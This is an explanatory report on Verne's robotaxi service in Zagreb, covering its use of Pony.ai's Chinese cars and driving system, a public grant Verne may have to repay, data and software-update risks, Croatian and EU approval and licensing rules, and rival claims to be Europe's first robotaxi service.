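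On 26 June 2024 in Sveta Nedelja, near Zagreb, Rimac presented the company's own car and the name Verne, after the writer Jules Verne. According to a photo caption in Glas Slavonije's *Verne* (2026), the robotaxi ignored Rimac's commands at the presentation.

The car is a hatchback with two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Verne chose two seats because most taxi rides carry only one or two people, ANSA reported at the time. The plan also included an app and a central base where staff would charge, clean and service the cars. Rides in Zagreb were to begin in 2026.

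Verne intended to build the two-seater itself. In February 2025 it told the news agency Hina that work was progressing on its factory in Lučko, just outside Zagreb, a joint project with the European property developer VGP. The building and its equipment were to be funded entirely with private money, and the first vehicles were due in 2026.

Verne always planned to use another company's driving system. In 2024 it expected to launch a Croatian car with a system from Mobileye, an Israeli firm controlled by the American chipmaker Intel. When it carried its first customers two years later, both the car and the driving system came from China.

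### Why the launch used a Chinese car

TNW reported in March 2026 that the two-seater was not yet on public roads. When Uber began taking bookings in August, the Slovenian article *Zagreb piše zgodovino, toda volan mora za zdaj ostati* contrasted the futuristic car Verne had promised with the Arcfox that customers would get.

Even a finished two-seater would have been an awkward car to launch the service with, because it has no steering wheel. Companies normally test robotaxis with an operator who can take the wheel, so Verne would have had to fit temporary controls or start without that safeguard. The Arcfox can carry passengers with or without an operator, with no change to its controls. The two-seater also faces a legal obstacle, since Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, told Mrazović that the rules it needs are not yet in place.

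Pony.ai already had robotaxis running commercially in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, so Verne did not have to wait for anyone to fit a new driving system into a new car. Pejković's account of the testing suggests that Pony.ai's cars first drove in Zagreb in autumn 2025, about half a year before the first paid rides.

It is less clear why Verne moved away from Mobileye. Timing seems to have been a major factor, since Verne had announced a 2026 launch and kept to that year, although with another company's car. Price, performance and Pony.ai's willingness to let a partner own the fleet may also have mattered.

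The car and the driving software can fairly be called Chinese, but the computer that runs the software uses processors from Nvidia, an American company. Pony.ai therefore depends on a US supplier, much as Verne depends on a Chinese one.

### Why Verne doesn't build its own system

Cindrić told Mrazović that Verne thinks all automated driving systems will be more or less the same in the foreseeable future, so it would rather work on what passengers do during the ride, such as watching films, than on the driving system.

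If he is right, buying is the sensible choice. A large engineering team needs years to build a driving system, and there would be little point in paying for that work when several suppliers already sell an equivalent. Verne could compare offers and switch to a better supplier when one came along. It has already switched once, before it had any customers.

The weak point is the time before self-driving systems become alike. Today they differ in where they can drive, how much human help they need and how long their track records are. A company that relies on one supplier has to accept that supplier's prices and priorities. If the cars brake needlessly at a junction, Verne's operators can report it, but Pony.ai's engineers have to fix it. Pony.ai could also sell the same system to a competitor in the next city.

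Changing suppliers gets harder once the service is running. The sensors, computer and software in the Arcfox come as a set, and a new supplier would have to map Zagreb and test its own system there. Cindrić's argument probably fits the 2030s better than it fits Verne's position now.

The Croatian two-seater may still use the Chinese system. *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* describes the company's Virtual Driver as "vehicle-agnostic", meaning that it can be installed in different models. Verne said in its launch announcement, reposted in eMove360's *VERNE ROBOTAXI IN ZAGREB*, that the two-seater would eventually join the service, but which system would drive it is an open question.

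### The public grant

Croatia's national recovery plan (NPOO), which distributes money from the EU's post-pandemic fund, includes a grant to develop Verne's two-seater. SAFU, the agency that finances and contracts EU programmes in Croatia, manages the contract.

SAFU paid half of the grant in advance. In such projects, the company normally then submits its costs and the agency checks which ones qualify. The grant covers a share of the qualifying costs and the company pays the rest. The company has to return any part of the advance that it cannot match with qualifying costs.

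The table combines the approved total from Večernji.hr's *Rimac vraća 89,7 milijuna eura! Verne predao ključnu dokumentaciju* with SAFU's figures from Glas Slavonije's *Što se događa s Rimčevim projektom robotaksija?* (31 August 2026). The last row is calculated by subtraction.

| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| €179.5 million | The whole grant, as approved |
| €89.7 million | The advance that SAFU paid in July 2023 |
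| €17.1 million | Project costs that SAFU had accepted by the end of August 2026 |
| €8.77 million | The grant's share of those costs, and so the part of the advance that Verne had justified |
| €80.9 million | The part of the advance that Verne had not yet justified |

Three years after Verne received the advance, SAFU had checked and accepted costs equal to just under a tenth of it. Verne may have spent more on the two-seater than it submitted.

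The grant paid for about 51% of the accepted costs. At that rate, the full €179.5 million would have required a project costing about €350 million, with Verne paying the rest.

### What Verne had to deliver

The project ended on 30 August 2026, a day before the EU's deadline for countries to meet the targets in their recovery plans. Glas Slavonije had reported on 8 April, the day the paid service opened, that Verne had won approval to postpone the project.

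Two days after it ended, Verne said the authorities had so far verified that the company had delivered all the test prototypes, that the prototypes had completed their tests, and that Croatia had adopted regulations on autonomous driving. The last is an odd result for a company to list, since only the state can adopt regulations.

Three targets still needed assessment, according to Glas Slavonije:

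- producing fully autonomous electric vehicles adapted to passengers with disabilities
- setting up the specialised infrastructure and getting it into operation
- issuing 50,000 free vouchers to people with disabilities for rides in fully autonomous vehicles.

Verne almost certainly missed the first. Six weeks after the deadline, Cindrić was still describing the two-seater as a car the company was working on and hoped to put on the road at some point.

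Verne could perhaps have printed and handed out 50,000 vouchers by the end of August, but their holders would have had no driverless rides to use them on. Those rides began only in September, by invitation and in the Arcfox. Fifty thousand rides is about ten times as many as the paid service had provided by mid-October. At that pace, the fleet would have needed around five years to honour the vouchers, even if it carried nobody else.

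If Verne missed a target, SAFU could end the contract and demand all the money back, or apply a "financial correction", which reduces the grant according to what the company failed to do. The amount would depend on the results and on which costs qualified. SAFU did not say in August that Verne would automatically lose the whole advance for missing a target.

### How much will Verne pay back?

Verne submitted its final claim on 29 September, the last possible day, and asked for no further costs. Croatian media drew different conclusions from this. The public broadcaster HRT reported in *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026) that Verne had not met all its obligations and would return the full €89.7 million, and attributed that interpretation to SAFU. Večernji.hr also reported in its headline that Rimac was returning the whole sum.

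Two other reports were more careful. tportal's *SAFU potvrdio ključan detalj o Rimčevim robotaksijima* (2026) said the amount would be known only after SAFU had gone through the documents. Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova*, published the next morning, said the agency was still checking what Verne had achieved and how much the company might have to return.

Later events fit the careful version better. On 13 October, two weeks after HRT's report, Pejković told Mrazović that SAFU was still assessing the project and that Verne was ready to repay everything if necessary. No final figure appears to have become public by early December.

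SAFU had said that Verne must return any unjustified part of the advance, and a final claim without new costs leaves about €80.9 million unjustified. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about the €8.77 million that SAFU had already accepted. Verne could keep that money if the agency counts the prototypes and tests as useful results, or lose it if the agency decides that the project failed because it produced no finished vehicle.

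### The critics and Verne's reply

Večernji.ba's *Propao projekt robotaksija* calls the project a failure and argues that the state in effect gave a private company an interest-free loan. The article puts the approved grant at €179.5 million, but SAFU paid out only half of it, so the loan argument applies only to that half.

Verne could still benefit considerably. A young company with no finished product would normally pay a high rate to borrow €89.7 million, if a bank would lend it the money. At a modest 4% a year, interest from July 2023 to September 2026 would come to about €11 million. If SAFU asks for the advance back without interest, Verne keeps that saving.

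Other applicants may also have lost out, because a different project funded in 2023 would have had three years to use the money before the EU's deadline. Returning the advance in full would not restore that time.

In the grant's defence, public grants for new technology exist because some projects fail, and an agency would have little reason to offer them only to projects that were certain to succeed. The contract also seems to be working as written, since Verne has to return money it cannot justify. It is harder to explain why SAFU paid out so much before Verne had more to show for it.

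Verne replies that critics are confusing two projects. Pejković told Mrazović that the present service has nothing to do with the recovery plan and runs entirely on private capital, of which Verne has raised more than €150 million. He said the public money went only into the two-seater. He named Uber, the Korean carmaker Kia and the Saudi investment fund among the investors. In early September the company had put the private total at more than €140 million. Both figures are rounded minimums, so they do not show that Verne raised another €10 million in between.

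The distinction is reasonable for the cars themselves. The Arcfox and Pony.ai's system were not part of the two-seater project, and nobody has shown that Verne bought them with the grant. Headlines saying the "robotaxi project" has collapsed can also mislead, because people in Zagreb were booking robotaxis the same week.

But Verne runs both projects. Its public and private funding totals roughly €240 million, and the advance made up more than a third of that. Engineers and lawyers who work on the two-seater gain experience that helps the present service, and private investors may have found Verne more attractive because it had €89.7 million of public money. Verne also lists regulations among the results of the grant project, and these concern the same technology that its paying customers now use.

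Repaying the advance would link the projects even more closely. The full advance equals about 60% of the private capital Pejković mentioned. If Verne has kept most of the advance, repayment should be easy. If it spent the money on the two-seater, new or existing investors will have to cover the gap, so their money would go toward past spending as well as more cars. Pejković has said a larger funding round will come next.

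### What the cars record

The car's cameras and lidars record the street continuously, and it also has microphones. A trip from a city-centre flat to the airport therefore produces pictures of pedestrians, number plates and the entrance to the passenger's building, along with exact times and positions.

The booking creates a second set of data, because an app needs a name or account, a way to pay and two addresses. Uber holds this data for its own customers, and Verne holds it for those who use its app. Pony.ai's system needs the pickup and drop-off locations but not the passenger's identity. This separation protects passengers only partly, because a daily trip between the same home and office can identify a person even without a name.

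Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, a company that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for it. Verne is probably responsible for the booking data in its own app. Responsibility for the street recordings depends on whether Pony.ai only handles them on Verne's behalf or also uses them for its own purposes, such as training its software.

### Where the data goes

Pony.ai's policy is to store each market's data locally. If that applies in Zagreb, the recordings should not be stored on servers in China. It is less clear who can access them and from where.

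Viewing data from abroad can matter as much as storing it there. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because employees in China could view Europeans' data remotely. TikTok had also told the regulator that it stored none of this data on Chinese servers, but later discovered that it had stored some there. The GDPR lets companies send data to China, but they have to show that it will be protected there to a European standard. That is difficult, partly because China's intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

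Pony.ai has a practical reason to want access to the cars' recordings, since it uses recordings of unusual situations to train its software. If a car in Zagreb misjudged a tram, Pony.ai could send the recording to China with faces and number plates blurred, send only a reconstruction that shows the tram and the car as moving boxes, or have staff in Europe examine the recording instead. Each method shares less than the full video but may also lose a detail that explains the mistake. It is unclear how the companies handle such cases in Zagreb.

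China has the same worry about foreign cars. In 2021 the Chinese military restricted Teslas from entering some of its sites because of the cars' cameras, and Tesla then announced that it would store data from Chinese customers' cars in China.

### Who controls the software

A supplier that can update a car's software can change how the car drives, and a government that can put pressure on the supplier might be able to stop a fleet. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that Yutong could reach the battery and power controls over the mobile network. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory disable the bus, but did not accuse Yutong of doing so.

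A robotaxi is more exposed than a bus in this respect, because software also steers it. Pony.ai left out remote driving, which is a good defence against someone who breaks into the operations centre. That would not help against a harmful update from the supplier, because the update would run on the car itself.

Verne could reduce that risk by testing each update on one car before the rest of the fleet gets it, or by insisting on an independent check of the software. Being able to block updates on its own would also help. Whether Verne's contract with Pony.ai allows any of this is not public.

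### American and European rules

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department adopted a rule restricting Chinese and Russian technology in connected passenger cars, citing the risk that China or Russia could collect sensitive data or interfere with vehicles remotely. From model year 2027, the rule bars new cars whose software for automated driving or external communication comes from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. Restrictions on communications hardware follow for model year 2030. Under the rule, a new Arcfox with Pony.ai's system could not be sold in the United States.

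The American rule depends on who made the software and does not require proof that a particular product is dangerous. Its supporters argue that inspectors cannot be expected to find a hidden function among millions of lines of code, especially when the next update can add one. Critics object that it shuts out suppliers that have done nothing wrong and leaves customers with fewer and perhaps more expensive systems. Both arguments apply to Zagreb, where the service would probably have started later, if at all, without a Chinese supplier.

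The EU has so far mostly set requirements that apply to every manufacturer. Manufacturers must comply with the GDPR, and new car models must meet United Nations rules on cybersecurity and software updates to get EU type approval. The UN rules require manufacturers to protect their cars from attackers and manage updates safely. They are based on the assumption that the manufacturer itself can be trusted, which critics of Chinese software dispute.

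In January 2026 the European Commission proposed going further, with a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on suppliers from countries the EU considers a security concern. The Commission counted connected and automated vehicles among the sensitive areas. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the proposal before it becomes law, and they can amend it. Even then, restricting Pony.ai would require further decisions about which countries, suppliers and parts to cover.

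An EU restriction on Pony.ai's system would probably hurt Verne more the later it came. Replacing the ten or so robotaxis that reporters counted in the spring would be a manageable setback. But the three companies want to run thousands within a few years, and a restriction at that point might force Verne to replace most of its fleet.

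## Which laws allow it, and what permission is still missing?

Croatian law already allows cars with an empty driver's seat on public roads and lets licensed companies sell rides in them. Verne can't yet sell such rides in Zagreb, partly because the city has not finished its own rules for them.

Four sets of rules apply to the service. EU law determines which vehicle models a company may register. Croatia's road-safety law covers how a driverless car must behave in traffic and who is responsible for it. Its transport law covers who may charge passengers, and the city decides where the cars may go.

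Croatia amended its national road safety and transport laws at the end of 2024, as tportal recalled this December. The details are in two final bills the government sent to parliament that autumn, Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa* (2024) on road safety and Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu* (2024) on transport. Parliament can still amend a final bill, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

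### Approving the car

A manufacturer needs type approval before anyone can register a new car model in the EU. An authority in one member state checks that the model meets the technical rules, and the approval is then valid in all the others. Most of these rules are written for cars with a driver. The rules on steering, for example, describe what has to happen when somebody turns the wheel.

In 2022 the EU added rules for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles, which are built to move without driver supervision. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, driving a set route between fixed points, and parking. Verne's paid zone, where customers choose their own addresses, resembles the first use, and the driverless route between Buzin and the airport resembles the second.

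To get approval, the manufacturer has to describe where the system will operate, show how it handles ordinary traffic, dangerous situations and its own faults, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as a possible yardstick. Verne plans to have 30 cars in 2027. If they ran 14 hours a day, they would take about 65 years to reach ten million hours. The approval authority therefore can't check the death rate by counting accidents in Zagreb, and has to rely on simulations, track tests and audits of the company's safety work.

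### What the limit of 1,500 counts

Fully automated vehicles have so far entered the EU market under a small-series scheme, which exempts them from some of the usual approval rules but limits their number. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) gives the limit as 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year in the EU.

The limit therefore applies to the model, whoever buys it. If Verne and a competitor in Spain both bought the same type of Arcfox, their cars would count towards the same 1,500. So would Verne's cars in other EU cities. But the count starts again every year, so a fleet of one type could reach 1,500 in the first year and 3,000 in the second. A different model, such as Verne's planned two-seater, would have a separate count.

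Verne's 30 cars would use 2% of one year's limit. But the companies want to run thousands of robotaxis within a few years, and the limit could then slow them down, especially if they wanted to open in several cities at once with the same car.

Alternatively, a member state can grant national approval to a small series, or a single car, under its own rules. The approval is valid in that country, but other member states can refuse to recognise it if they have good reason to think their own requirements are stricter. The road-safety bill lists a national certificate for a single vehicle among the documents that allow a first registration in Croatia.

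National approval would have been the simplest route for about ten cars imported from China, and Verne may well have used it, but there is no public information on which approval the Arcfoxes hold. Cars with national approval would not count towards the EU's limit of 1,500, but Verne would have to apply again in the next country.

It also matters what the authority approved. Approval of the Arcfox as an ordinary electric car would let a person drive it around Zagreb, but would not settle whether the driving system may carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

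### What changed in 2026

The EU began to lift the limit in 2026, but only for parking. Regulation 2026/481, which the Commission adopted on 3 March, sets requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to a space in a car park at no more than 30 km/h. The rules took effect on 24 March, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

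In June, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added valet parking to the list of systems that manufacturers can have approved for an unlimited number of cars. It didn't add robotaxis, so the limit of 1,500 probably still applies to them.

The Commission wrote that it was lifting the limit "starting with" parking, which suggests that other uses will follow. The United Nations forum that sets international vehicle rules took a step towards this in June, when it adopted a regulation on automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Manufacturers could then design for one standard in many countries. The EU would still have to add that standard to its own approval list before anyone could register robotaxis without a limit.

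Under a change in Regulation 2026/481, a manufacturer seeking EU approval must make arrangements with every organisation that helps develop, build or operate the driving system, so that all of them follow the safety-management rules. If the Zagreb cars went through this procedure, those arrangements would have to cover BAIC, Pony.ai and Verne.

### Why the steering wheel stays

Hina reporter Mrazović wrote in October that Verne's cars must keep their steering wheel and pedals. Neither of the two Croatian bills requires this. According to the government's explanation of the road-safety bill, the law already exempted fully automated vehicles from the rule that a driver must sit in the driver's seat and steer.

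The requirement more likely comes from vehicle approval. The Arcfox was approved as a car with manual controls. Under the road-safety bill, a company that replaces a series part must have the changed parts tested before the car goes on the road. Verne presumably had to do this when it replaced the front passenger seat with a display. Removing the steering wheel and brake pedal would be a far bigger change, because inspectors care most about steering and braking.

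Under EU law, a car that either a person or the system can drive is called a dual-mode vehicle. The Commission explains that UN rules on steering and braking now include requirements for these vehicles. A car without manual controls fits these rules less well and depends more on the exemptions in the small-series scheme.

The small-series scheme has been open to cars like Verne's two-seater since 2022, in limited numbers, so it is unclear what Filip Cindrić, Verne's director of operations, meant when he said that the rules for the two-seater were not yet in place. He may have meant approval for larger numbers, or Croatian rules. A steering wheel is also useful on a driverless car because an employee can drive the car away if it gets stuck.

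### The Croatian road-safety law

The road-safety bill's new rules on driverless traffic apply only to a "fully automated vehicle", in which no driver is expected or needed to step in. They do not apply to an "automated vehicle", which can drive itself for a time without constant supervision but in which a driver is still expected or needed to step in.

The bill also defines two kinds of operator, one in the car and one remote, neither of whom drives. The operator in the car may switch the driving system on or off, tell it to stop safely, change the route and help passengers in an emergency. When the car is stationary, the operator may also confirm a manoeuvre that the system has proposed. If the car has stopped because of a problem, the operator can have the system move it to a better place nearby, at no more than 6 km/h. A remote operator can do the same things, as long as it is safe to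 do them remotely.

Remote staff in Zagreb seem to fit this definition, because they can advise the car but cannot steer it. The safety operator on Verne's paid rides does more than this and is closer to what the law calls a driver, because the operator sits behind the wheel and can take over the driving at full speed.

Both kinds of operator need a driving licence and a certificate of training, and they must be in Croatia while they work. Verne therefore could not move this work to a cheaper operations centre abroad, and Pony.ai's staff in China could not act as remote operators for cars in Zagreb. If an operator works during a driving ban, the police must take the car off the road.

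The owner of a fully automated car must be a company or another legal person, and the car must be registered in Croatia for public transport. Under these rules, a private individual could not buy one for the family.

The owner must also look after the car's "safety settings" so that it does not endanger traffic. The bill doesn't define these settings. Verne sets the cars' maximum speed, for example, but Pony.ai writes the software that controls when they brake. A court might have to decide how closely Verne must check a software update before installing it.

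Fully automated vehicles must carry visible signs identifying them as such. Anyone who deliberately obstructs one, for instance by jumping out in front of it to see whether it stops, can be fined between €1,000 and €5,000. The government added the word "deliberately" after the first debate in parliament, which should protect people who step into the road by mistake.

The owner faces higher penalties, with a fine of €10,000 to €132,000 for a company whose car leaves its permitted area without approval. If it happens again, the authorities also temporarily seize the car.

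The interior ministry has the strongest power. If a fully automated vehicle causes an incident that seriously endangers traffic, and no operator had intervened, the ministry must ban that type of vehicle until the fault is fixed. The company cannot appeal, but it can challenge the ban in an administrative court. Verne uses one car model with one driving system, so a single serious incident could stop all its driverless rides. It's less clear whether the ban would also stop paid rides in the same cars with an operator at the wheel.

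### Who answers for an offence

The road-safety bill makes the owner responsible when a fully automated vehicle runs a red light, whereas a human driver would pay their own fine. In Zagreb, the owner would be Verne. The fine is what a private person would pay plus €230, so an offence that costs a driver €130 would cost the company €360.

The owner is not responsible for what an unauthorised person does with the car; the government gave hacking as an example. The owner also avoids the fine if someone else was at fault, but has to name them and explain what they did. According to the government, the party at fault can be the company that makes the driving system. The authorities would fine that company if the software had a defect that the owner was not responsible for.

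This could be awkward for Verne, which would have to show that its own supplier had made a mistake, probably with data that only the supplier can fully interpret. Verne would presumably just pay a fine of a few hundred euros, but the question becomes more important after a serious accident.

Sabina Glasovac, a Social Democrat member of parliament, asked about criminal liability during the 2024 debate. The government answered that only legal persons can own these cars and that Croatian courts can already punish companies for crimes. A conviction normally depends on what a responsible person in the company did, so a prosecutor might struggle to show who was to blame if nobody at Verne knew about a software fault.

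### Who pays after a crash

Several other members of parliament wanted the road-safety law itself to explain who pays for injuries, deaths and damage. The government declined because it had already put compensation for harm caused by fully automated vehicles into the law on compulsory motor insurance.

A pedestrian hit by a driverless robotaxi can claim directly from the car's insurer, as after an ordinary accident. EU rules require personal injury cover of at least €6.45 million per accident, or €1.3 million per injured person. Because the owner of a moving car is generally liable even without fault, the pedestrian does not have to prove that the software made an error. The owner can avoid paying if the pedestrian alone caused the accident and the owner could not have foreseen or prevented it. The insurer might argue this if the pedestrian ran out from behind a parked van, and the dispute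 would then be about what the car could have done in time.

A collision with another moving car is more complicated, because Croatian law usually divides that damage according to fault. If neither side was at fault, the two owners normally share it equally. Fault is harder to judge for a robotaxi than for a driver who was looking at a phone, because a court would have to choose a standard. It could ask whether a careful human would have avoided the crash or whether a better driving system would have, and the answers may differ.

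### What the owner must keep as evidence

The car's recordings will often be the best evidence. The road-safety bill requires the owner to save driving data when an operator intervenes or the car goes into a safe stop, and after an accident, a dangerous situation, or an unexpected turn or lane change, and to keep it for 30 days. The owner stores video only if the car's event recorder has been triggered, and must then keep it for 90 days. Courts and authorities can use both the data and the video, and anything that has become evidence in a case must be kept until the case is over.

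These periods are short for somebody who learns late that they need the recordings. If a robotaxi cuts in front of a cyclist, who falls without touching the car and goes to a lawyer six weeks later, Verne may already have deleted the driving data. There may also be no video, because event recorders normally react to a sudden change of speed or an impact, and the car might have detected neither.

Ivan Račan, another member of parliament, raised the opposite concern, saying it was unclear how the owner would protect the data and prevent misuse. The government replied that EU rules set the scope and storage periods, and that data protection law covers personal information. The bill limits access to a responsible person at the company and people authorised by that person, and requires a log of everyone who opens a stored video. Deleting a stored video too early carries a fixed fine of €132,000.

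### A licence to carry passengers

The transport bill creates a new kind of public transport, called automated road passenger transport, alongside buses and taxis. Only a company registered in Croatia may offer it. Customers order and pay through an app, which must show the maximum price and the planned route beforehand. One booking covers one passenger or a group who belong together, so a company could not use this licence to fill a car with strangers going the same way.

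The cars may drive in public transport lanes and pick up and drop off passengers at bus stops and taxi stands. Every trip must start and end inside the area named in the licence.

The transport ministry issues the licence, and the bill lists ten conditions. Most are familiar from other transport licences. The company needs a good reputation, enough money, no tax debts, a qualified transport manager, a base in Croatia and at least one registered vehicle of its own. Four conditions deal with driverless cars in particular:

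- The company has enough operators, in the cars or working remotely, for the number of vehicles on the road.
- The local authority has given its approval.
- The company has confirmation that the vehicle meets the approval rules.
- The ministry has issued a report on a test of the service, carried out with a registered car in real traffic.

The bill requires only a "sufficient" number of remote operators and leaves the specific number to a ministerial rulebook. That number will have a large effect on costs, because a company that needs one operator for every car saves much less on wages than a company that needs one for every ten.

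A company that fails to get the licence cannot appeal to a higher authority, but it can sue.

### What the present rides run on

Verne has charged passengers since April, although the city had not yet made the rules that must precede local approval. If the adopted law follows the bill, the paid rides cannot be running under the new licence. Legally, they are most likely ordinary taxi rides, with the safety operator as the driver.

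Other details fit this explanation. Uber's customers get a robotaxi through a normal UberX or Comfort request, and Net.hr's *RevoIucija na zagrebačkim ulicama* (2026) describes the person supervising the ride as a licensed operator. The transport bill also introduces a card for taxi drivers, who must be at least 21, with special training and no serious criminal record. Verne's operators may have such cards. If they count as drivers, they have to watch the road like any other driver, and they could be fined personally when the system runs a red light.

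The driverless rides must have a different legal basis, since nobody in the car could count as the driver. Avto-magazin called them a new phase of testing. According to the government's explanation of the road-safety bill, such tests may take place only on roads whose managing body has approved them. Beyond the approved area, the company also needs the transport ministry's consent. The bill lets companies use temporary number plates for test drives with prototypes too, but that would probably be more useful for Verne's two-seater than for the Arcfox, which is already in production.

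Verne invites its driverless passengers and does not charge them. The law may be one reason, because the transport law's definition depends on an order through an app and a payment, so a free ride for a guest seems to fall outside it. Verne's plan to offer its employees driverless rides on more than 100 kilometres of road would probably work on the same basis, as long as the employees don't pay and the road managers agree.

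Staff already watch these rides remotely, as *Taksiji bez vozača od danas na ulicama Zagreba* (2026) reported on 11 September. A commercial service would legally need a remote operator, but the bill doesn't require the operator to watch every car all the time.

### The city's proposal

Local authorities in Croatia already regulate traffic on their own streets. The 2024 amendment also lets them decide where fully automated vehicles may drive, but they need the interior ministry's consent. As Večernji.hr reported, the city has to make this decision before it can approve a transport service.

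Zagreb is now working on that decision. It wants to add one point and one article to its general traffic rules, consolidated in Grad Zagreb's *Odluka o uređenju prometa* (2023). The new article would let fully automated vehicles use all public traffic areas open to motor vehicles. Pedestrian zones would stay closed to them, as they are to other cars. tportal reported that the proposal would apply to every operator, not only Verne, and that it sets no maximum number of cars and no starting date for commercial driverless rides.

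Because the city's rule is broad, nobody needs to change it each time Verne adds a street. Other authorities can still set limits, since the ministry specifies an area in each licence and the interior ministry can ban a type of car. The city could instead have opened a few main roads first, or only the districts south of the river Sava, and added more as the cars performed well.

On the other hand, the city would give up an easy way to control the growth of these services. Ten robotaxis make no difference to traffic in Zagreb, but a thousand might, particularly if they drove around empty between customers. The city would then have to amend its rules again to limit their number.

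On 3 December the change was still a proposal. It is not clear whether taxi companies, residents or opposition politicians have objected to it.

An earlier change to the same rules suggests what steps may come next. The city consulted the public online from 12 July to 11 August 2024 (Grad Zagreb, *Obrazac izvješća o provedenom savjetovanju s javnošću*, 2024). Under the draft *Odluka o izmjenama i dopunama Odluke o uređenju prometa* (Grad Zagreb, 2024), the City Assembly would then vote, with the prior consent of the interior and culture ministries. If the city consults for a month again, the assembly will probably not vote before early 2027.

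### The airport is in another town

Zagreb's airport is in Velika Gorica, a town with its own local government, so Zagreb's rule cannot open roads there. For commercial driverless trips to the airport, Velika Gorica could adopt a similar rule, or Verne could use the provision in the road-safety bill that lets the transport ministry approve driving outside the permitted area.

The licence would also have to include the airport, because the cars may pick up and drop off passengers only inside the area it covers. Leaving the airport out would be a serious problem for Verne, whose driverless cars have so far driven almost nowhere except to and from it.

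### What Verne still needs

The table lists the steps the law appears to require before Verne can sell driverless rides in Zagreb, and how far each had progressed by early December 2026.

| Step | Who decides | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the car for driving without a driver | A vehicle approval authority | Not public; the cars already carry passengers with an operator |
| A traffic rule for fully automated vehicles | Zagreb's City Assembly, with the interior ministry's consent | Proposed |
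| Local approval for the service | The city of Zagreb | Has to wait for the traffic rule |
| Permission for roads in Velika Gorica | Velika Gorica or the transport ministry | Not public for paid rides |
| Report on a test of the service | The transport ministry | Not public |
| Enough trained operators | The transport ministry, under its rulebook | Not public for a driverless fleet |
| Licence for automated passenger transport | The transport ministry | Has to wait for the other conditions |

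Verne wants to open driverless rides to everybody in Zagreb in 2027. The city could finish its part early that year if the assembly agrees. The ministry's test may take longer, probably depending on how much of the zone Verne wants the first licence to cover. A licence for the airport route alone would be easier to test for, but the driverless service would then cover much less than the 90 square kilometres where customers can already book rides with an operator.

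## Is it Europe's first robotaxi service?

Zagreb was probably the first place in Europe, excluding Russia, where the public could book and pay for a robotaxi. Self-driving vehicles had already carried passengers elsewhere in Europe, and Verne still doesn't sell rides without an operator.

Whether Zagreb's service is Europe's first depends on what counts as a robotaxi service. The test could be carrying passengers in a self-driving vehicle, being open to everyone, charging a fare, or running with no staff on board. The strictest definition requires all four in a single ride.

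### How the claim changed between April and October

Pony.ai's announcement of the April launch, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, quotes Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković: "For the first time in Europe, there is a real commercial robotaxi service." This version of the claim to be first is about charging fares and being open to the public. The announcement does not mention the operator behind the wheel.

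The September claim is about the operator. In *Pony.ai and Verne Kick Off Fully Driverless Robotaxi Test Rides in Zagreb*, the companies described "fully driverless Robotaxi test rides with passengers on public roads" and called them "a European first". They did not claim that the rides were on sale. But in the closing background paragraph about Verne, they shortened the April claim to "Europe's first robotaxi service", omitting the word "commercial".

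Euronews also left that word out in October. Its English headline described the reporter as "driverless in Europe's first robotaxi", so a reader could easily conclude that the first paid service and the first driverless one were the same. The Spanish edition called the car Europe's first driverless robotaxi, which is closer to the September claim. The French edition called it the first European robotaxi, although the car and its driving system are Chinese.

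Some news reports attributed the claim to Verne. AFP's story in The Star in May described what Verne "says is" Europe's first robotaxi service. The Next Web's *Europe’s first commercial robotaxi service is live in Zagreb* (2026) attributed the claim to Verne in the text but not in the headline. In October, *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje* (2026) repeated it as fact.

### Passengers before Zagreb

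Years before Verne opened, a converted Toyota Proace van with a safety driver at the wheel carried passengers on a public transport line in Schaffhausen, northern Switzerland. It ran as line 13 between the railway station and Stahlgiesserei, a redevelopment area (Kanton Zürich, 2024). The Swiss Federal Roads Office's *Übersicht über laufende Pilotversuche Intelligente Mobilität in der Schweiz* (ASTRA, 2026) dates the trial from 3 February 2023 to 28 February 2025.

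It drove itself at no more than 30 km/h, but its permit allowed it to run 24 hours a day all year, even in snow or heavy rain. Verne's paid service, by contrast, did not run at night when it opened.

In March 2025 the French carmaker Renault offered free rides in Barcelona on a self-driving bus, with a driving system supplied by the Chinese company WeRide. ABC News' *Driverless 'bus of the future' is tested in Barcelona* reports that the bus ran in ordinary traffic on Passeig de Gràcia, one of the city's main boulevards.

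Some vehicles had also operated without a driver, but not with passengers on public roads. A vehicle from the Swiss company Loxo delivered groceries from a Migros supermarket to employees of the lift manufacturer Schindler in Ebikon, near Lucerne. The Canton of Zurich described the project in 2024 as driverless and Level 4.

A closer rival to the Zagreb service is at Zurich Airport, where two WeRide shuttle buses made their first trips without a safety driver at the beginning of September 2026, while staff monitored them from a remote cockpit. The airport announced this in *Automated shuttle buses now operate without a safety driver on board* (2026) on 9 September, one day before Pony.ai and Verne announced their European first. The buses stay on the airport's premises.

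Pony.ai and Verne's September claim to be first depends on most of its wording. "With passengers" excludes Loxo's grocery deliveries, "on public roads" excludes the airport buses, and "robotaxi" excludes buses in general.

### London

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, almost five months after Verne opened in Zagreb. They started with a small number of electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). A person behind the wheel can steer or brake if something goes wrong.

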